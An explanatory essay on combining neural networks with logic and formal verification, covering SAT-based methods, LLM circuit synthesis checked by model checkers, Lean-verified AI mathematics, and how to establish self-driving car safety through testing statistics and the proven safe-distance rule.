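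The team tested ADDMC on 1,914 problems, more than half of them from probabilistic inference. It solved 1,404 within the time limit, including 124 that none of four rival programs could solve. The best rival solved 1,587. Rounding errors made the programs disagree on some answers. On the 1,008 problems that all five programs solved, ADDMC's answer differed from all the others seven times, and the answer from a rival called Cachet did so 55 times. A follow-up, *DPMC* (2020), can run the calculation on tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks also use.

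Kyrillidis, Shrivastava and colleagues (2019), in *FourierSAT*, a paper that Vardi co-wrote, bring logic even closer to machine learning. They write true as −1 and false as +1, and turn each clause into a polynomial that equals −1 when the clause is true and +1 when it is false. For "x or y" the polynomial is

−½ + ½x + ½y + ½xy.

For a formula with m clauses, the sum F of these polynomials can reach −m only if the formula has a solution. FourierSAT lets the variables take any value between −1 and 1 and lowers F by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. An ordinary local-search solver flips one variable at a time, and its score improves only when another clause becomes true. Gradient descent can instead adjust all the variables slightly at once to lower F.

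These in-between values behave like probabilities. Randomly rounding a variable with value a makes it true with probability (1 − a)/2, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 correspond to x = 0.4 and y = −0.2, where the polynomial equals −0.44. The expected number of true clauses after rounding is (m − F)/2, here (1 + 0.44)/2 = 0.72, which matches the weighted count. With several clauses, the two methods give different answers because FourierSAT tracks the average number of true clauses, which is easy to calculate, while weighted model counting gives the probability that all of them are true at once.

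FourierSAT solved all 300 problems in a test of finding a hidden parity rule in noisy data, while the local-search solver WalkSAT solved 79. CryptoMiniSat, a mature solver, roughly tied with FourierSAT on that test and beat it on two other sets of problems. FourierSAT's main limitation is that it cannot prove that a formula has no solution. When it fails to find one, there may be none, or the descent may have got stuck. This is a serious problem for verification, where a solution describes a fault and engineers usually hope that there is none.

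### A network proposes and a checker decides

Another way to join the two is to have a network suggest an answer and a symbolic tool check it. The best recent evidence comes from reactive synthesis, which means building a system automatically from its specification so that it is correct whatever its environment does. For the arbiter, an engineer would write only G(request → F grant), and the tool would work out the states and transitions. Some specifications are impossible to meet, and a synthesis tool should detect them. For example, no circuit can grant the bus exactly when a request will arrive one step later.

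LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Checking a finished design is far easier, so it makes sense to let an unreliable program guess the design and a reliable one check it.

The paper *Natural Synthesis* (May 2026) applies this idea to reasoning models, which are language models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

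1. The researchers give the model a specification, without the comments and names that might hint at a solution.
2. The model writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. If it judges the specification impossible, it writes a module that plays the environment and defeats every possible circuit.
3. A model checker, nuXmv, tests whether the module does what it should in every run.
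4. If the module fails, the model receives the counterexample and tries again, up to twice.

The researchers used all 1,586 specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, which the dedicated tool ltlsynt had won.

| System | Solved at first attempt | Solved after two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | no repairs |
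| SemML (runner-up) | 1,295 | no repairs |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the specifications and ltlsynt 82%. The comparison did not control for computing power. The dedicated tools had an hour and 160 GB of memory per problem, while the language models ran on their developers' servers. The benchmarks are public, so the language models may have seen some of them in training. If so, their scores would be a worse guide to how they would perform on new specifications, but each circuit that passed the check is still correct.

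This result is mixed for Vardi's tradition. The dedicated tools search for designs using automata and game-solving algorithms that specialists developed over decades. A general-purpose language model is now better at finding designs, much as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. But the researchers still needed a model checker to know which designs worked.

The check can also cover fewer cases than the goal requires. In another experiment, the researchers asked the models for circuits that would work for any number of clients. No algorithm can verify this in general, so they checked particular numbers, up to the largest in the competition. The models' circuits passed for about 35 to 38 of the 57 specifications. One specification describes a detector that signals when all its clients have finished. A design that passes with 27 clients might still fail with 28.

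### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can divide the work in the same way by using a proof checker. The best known is Lean, which appeared in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. In his talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the system's creator, explains that it relies on a small trusted kernel and that other programs can check its proofs independently. Readers therefore do not have to care whether a proof came from a careful mathematician or from a language model that made many wrong guesses first.

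In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42% a few days after the release.

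Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Even when the code states a main theorem, somebody has to compare it with the intended one. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it. The comparison can take a lot of work. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's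 meaning depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after borrowing a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let it accept a false theorem, so it is a good idea to check important proofs with a second program.

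OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 shows how much a short formal statement can settle. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure, so a single exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists. OpenAI also claims in the accompanying papers that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

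### Do reasoning models already think slowly?

These results raise an objection to Vardi's mapping. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps, detects mistakes and tries again, which looks like slow thinking inside a neural network. *Natural Synthesis* provides direct evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt at its highest reasoning setting, but only 123 with no reasoning steps. For each model, every doubling of reasoning added roughly the same number of solutions. The symbolic tool was used only to check these first attempts. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof likewise write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally.

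The objection is correct that the mapping no longer describes what networks can do, since they now do much of the deliberate work as well as quick perception. It was reasonable to associate deep learning with quick perception when its main successes were in recognising images and speech.

It is a weaker argument against using logic, because slow thinking can still go wrong. In the same experiment, 194 of GPT-5.5's first answers failed the check. Without the model checker, an engineer would have had no reliable way to tell them from the 1,392 good ones, and its counterexamples helped the model solve 75 more. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Better reasoning makes such errors rarer, but a checker can establish that a particular answer is correct.

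Advocates of neurosymbolic AI have usually made a broader case. Lamb and colleagues argued in 2020 that combining learning with symbolic reasoning would help make AI trustworthy, explainable and robust. Others point out that outsiders can inspect explicit rules and correct a system by adding a statement, and that modern logic is more flexible than its critics assume because it can handle probabilities. The results of 2026 most strongly support a narrower version, in which networks do most of the reasoning and logic checks the answers.

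That version works for circuits and theorems because people can state exactly what a correct answer is. It would help only partly with the stop sign. A model checker could prove that the car always brakes when its network classifies something as a stop sign, but there is no formal definition of a stop sign to check that classification against.

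## What would make an AI system trustworthy

Nobody can write a formal definition of a stop sign, so the maker of a self-driving car needs another way to show that the car is safe. In his Vienna slides, Vardi compares two approaches. The data-driven approach is to drive a billion miles. The other is to combine a million miles of data with reasoning, an idea he credits to Amnon Shashua, the computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

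### How many miles are enough

If a car has probability p of a fatal crash in any given mile, the probability that it drives N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). After the car has driven N miles without a fatal crash, a tester can reject with 95% confidence any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. The probability equals 5% when pN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/N. To show with this confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company must drive it about 300 million miles without one.

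Human drivers in the US are roughly that safe. The research institute RAND gives 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. That rate lowers the requirement to 275 million miles, the number *Certified Control* (2021) cites. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes 9.2/p miles instead of 3/p, according to the formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). A single fatal crash during testing raises the requirement for 95% confidence to about 4.7/p.

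Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, expect society to demand much more of machines than of people. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and aim for one per billion hours. Testing for that rate at 30 miles an hour would take 30 billion miles of driving. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning code, because even one new line might cause a new kind of failure.

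Road driving by itself has nevertheless produced better evidence than Vardi's example suggests. In 2021, *Certified Control* judged Waymo's 20 million miles impressive but far too few. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With 95% confidence, Waymo's rate is below 0.03 such crashes per million miles, while the human rate is 0.21. This comparison combines serious injuries with deaths, so it does not establish the death rate.

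A good average is also weak evidence of safety in unusual conditions. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. It had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make the earlier miles hard to interpret, a concern similar to the objection about a changed line of code.

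*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that an assessor with suitable prior grounds for confidence in a car might need only 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million. The method is stricter when there are deaths, and in an example with 43 deaths it required 10 to 20 times as many miles as other Bayesian methods.

### The safe-distance model

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide driving into sensing what is on the road, planning what to do, and acting. Engineers can test sensing on recorded data and rerun the test after every update, because the recording would have been much the same whatever the software did. They can't test planning this way, because the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision. The team therefore proposes proving that the planning is safe.

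Its simplest rule says how far a car must stay behind another. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes only as hard as it guarantees to. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the braking it guarantees, and b_max is the hardest braking of the front car.

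If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 m.

The proof that this rule prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. A car at a safe distance can't hit the one in front without the gap first becoming unsafe. When that happens, the rear car must respond as the formula describes, and by the definition of d it will stop in time even in the worst case. If the gap becomes safe again before the car stops, the same argument applies from that moment.

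A reader at another company spotted an error in the original derivation, and Braun (2018) explains it in *Minimum safe distance*. The derivation treated the rear car as travelling at its top speed for the whole response time, which made the distance too long by ½·a·ρ², or 25 cm in this example. The formula above includes the correction. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later proved the absence of collisions along a lane using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. They also translated the rules into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

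### What the proof leaves open

The guarantee holds only while the assumptions do. Changing one of them at a time in the example gives these distances:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 40.4 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The response takes 1.5 s | 73.4 m |

A car that keeps a gap of 40.4 m could crash in any of the last three situations. Engineers could choose more cautious values, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that drivers who treated every car ahead as if it were standing still would obstruct traffic. The researchers want regulators to set reasonable values.

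They aim to ensure that the car never causes an accident, by defining the legal duty of care mathematically. According to the proof, there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules. They don't promise that the car will never crash, since a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

The largest gap is perception. The formula needs the true positions and speeds of other cars, but the car has only estimates from its sensors and the software that interprets them. That software can miss an object, report one that isn't there, misjudge its position or misread its meaning. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car has to brake at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane, but can continue if the vehicle is at the roadside. A position error of 5 m, about 3% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two. A verified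 distance rule also would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction closure, because staying out of closures is a separate requirement that depends on recognising them.

Strauss and Mitsch add monitors that check, while the car is moving, whether the verified model allows the change between successive measurements. A monitor can detect that the front car is braking harder than the model allows, but by then it may be too late to stop. The monitor also depends on the same kind of measurements as the car.

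Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they need only about 100,000 hours of recorded data, or 3 million miles, to validate sensing to their standard of one death per billion hours. They rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. For example, if each system fails once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/N rule, it takes about 95,000 hours to establish each system's rate.

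In Vardi's example, the proof removes planning from the road test, but the reduction from billions of miles to millions comes largely from assuming that the two systems fail independently. If fog, for example, made just 1% of one system's failures coincide with the other's, joint failures would be about 300 times more frequent than if they failed independently.

### Verifying AI systems and AI-written code

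The same difficulties arise for other AI systems. Engineers need a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a specification. All three are hard to write for systems that learn from data.

An engineer can't prove that a crash is impossible if other road users may do anything physically possible, but ruling out too much of their behaviour produces a proof that doesn't apply on real roads. Assigning probabilities to people's behaviour is a compromise, but somebody has to estimate those probabilities.

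Perception has no formal specification, but engineers can specify what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which perception errors would make the car break that rule. For example, failing to detect a van is harmful, though mistaking it for a lorry may be harmless.

The number of possible inputs is another problem. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 values, a number with over 4 million digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise that no camera on a car would record. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, therefore argues in *Trustworthy AI* that a proof about a learned model should cover the data the model will realistically receive, not all possible data. But somebody has to describe that data formally, and the description may be wrong.

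Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks. A common one is robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. Wing describes tools that do this with interval analysis. Suppose a tiny network reports a stop sign when 2x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. If each number can change by up to 0.1, the result must lie between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. That whole range is above 1, which proves that the answer stays the same for infinitely many inputs. In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Tools can split the input ranges into smaller ones, but the number of ranges grows quickly.

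Wing mentions that graffiti can make a classifier miss a stop sign, so robustness is worth having. But robustness to small changes in every pixel does not cover graffiti, and a robust network can still give the same wrong answer throughout that range of changes.

These techniques are still far from verifying a whole AI system. AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* collects the abstracts for a 2026 conference where Vardi was also a speaker. In it, Wing presents the verification of learned models as a research agenda, and David Dill of Stanford writes that the dream of guaranteeing correctness before deployment is mostly unrealised even for ordinary hardware and software.

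Dill is more hopeful about using AI to verify programs. He thinks formal verification has remained a specialty because correctness is hard to define and proofs take so much computation and expert work. He says coding agents could help with both, although getting them to work systematically and show good judgement is a challenge. AI-written code is also easier to verify than the network that wrote it, because it is an ordinary program. An agent could write braking software and prove that it brakes whenever the gap falls below d. The proof would hold even if the agent were unreliable, but it would not cover the agent's next program.

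Readers of such a proof also have to trust the proof checker. Two of the independent checkers for Lean proofs have now been through formal verification themselves, according to de Moura's interview with Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

These results support Vardi's view that learning and logic belong together, but none of them are his. Shashua's team devised the distance rule, Strauss and Mitsch verified it, and de Moura created Lean.

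### Explanation and justification

In the Vienna slides, Vardi treats explainability as one requirement regulators could place on automated decisions. He argues that people must be able to understand an AI system's results, so explanations must be high-level and therefore use logic.

The last step is doubtful. A list of a network's weights is certainly too low-level to help anyone, but a doctor can give a high-level explanation without formal logic, either in plain English or by comparing a patient with earlier ones. A logical argument can also be unreadable, like the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

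In Vardi and Steffen's interview, Vardi instead says, "I do not need explanations. I need justifications." He credits the idea to a talk he had heard that morning. If somebody recommends something to him, he will ask why, but he wants to know whether he should accept the reason. The interview came out in February 2025, but he probably gave it before the Vienna lecture, so we can't conclude from the dates that he gave up on explanation.

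The distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it is useful. If a bank's software rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the postcode may accurately explain the decision without justifying it. Conversely, if a language model proposes a circuit and a model checker proves it correct, engineers have good grounds for using the design even if nobody knows why the model produced it. Wing's definition of explainability combines the two ideas, since a system meets it when its outcome can be justified by an explanation that people can understand.

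Whether a proof is a justification depends on who is asking. It justifies the distance rule to an engineer who accepts the formula's assumptions. A passenger who can't follow the proof has to trust the people who checked it, and Braun's correction shows that a proof can contain mistakes. A machine-checked proof reduces that problem, but the passenger still has to trust somebody's judgement that 8 m/s² is a reasonable limit for the front car's braking. For a person injured because a car braked harder than that, the proof explains why the software left too small a gap, but it doesn't show that the limit was fair.

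Many justifications aren't proofs. Vardi says that he trusts planes without fully understanding them, and that he had recently got a COVID booster, trusting that it was safe. Evidence from trials justifies taking a vaccine without proving that it will work for a particular person. On this view, Waymo's crash record can also justify riding in its cars, at least on the kinds of road where the company collected the data.

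### What proof cannot supply

Vardi concludes from such examples that trust requires responsible producers. Most people can't judge the safety of the technology they use, so they have to rely on the companies that make it. His example is Boeing, which he says cut corners with the 737 MAX, leading to hundreds of deaths. Proving that the plane's flight-control software met its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified.

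Vardi also worries about who directs research. In his slides, he calls the movement of computing research to large technology companies "the real paradigm shift". The part of the US National Science Foundation that funds about 80% of the country's academic computer science had a budget of about $1.5 billion in 2024, while a Google executive said the company would spend more than $100 billion on AI. The sums are not directly comparable, since Google's may include spending other than research. Vardi objects that universities exist to serve the common good, whereas companies put profit first. He cites a dispute over a 2021 paper in which Google researchers claimed that machine learning beat older methods of laying out chips. The critic Igor Markov later found that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting substantially undermined the paper.

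Corporate research can still serve the public if outsiders can check it. Mobileye had a commercial interest in its safety model, but it published the derivation. That allowed a stranger to find the error and university researchers to verify the rule.

Vardi wants an AI regulator that includes lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts. In the safe-distance model, for example, physicists can calculate the gap needed for a given braking limit, but choosing that limit means weighing crash risk against traffic flow, which is partly a legal and moral decision.

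Vardi's vision for AI is to "slow down". He wants people to discuss a technology's benefits, risks and consequences before companies release it, and he compares AI with nuclear energy, where governments recognised the dangers and regulated early. In a lecture hosted by Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology (2025), he argued that computing and economics have valued efficiency too highly and resilience too little. A second, independent sensing system illustrates the trade-off, because it costs money and is useful mainly when the first fails.

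The industry replies that regulation stifles innovation. Vardi answers that society may need to slow down risky innovation, because innovation is only a means and the goal should be the public good. That is a good reply to anyone who values innovation in itself, but delay can also harm the public. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off city streets would lead to more serious injuries. Vardi makes a similar point about the pandemic. He had expected a vaccine to take five years, and he thinks that wait would have been disastrous.

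A regulator therefore needs some way to decide which innovations to slow down, but in the interview Vardi suggests only discussing risks early and passing forward-looking laws. California's order to Waymo is a narrower slowdown. It keeps the company's driverless cars off freeways until Waymo can show that they respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but lets them continue on surface streets.
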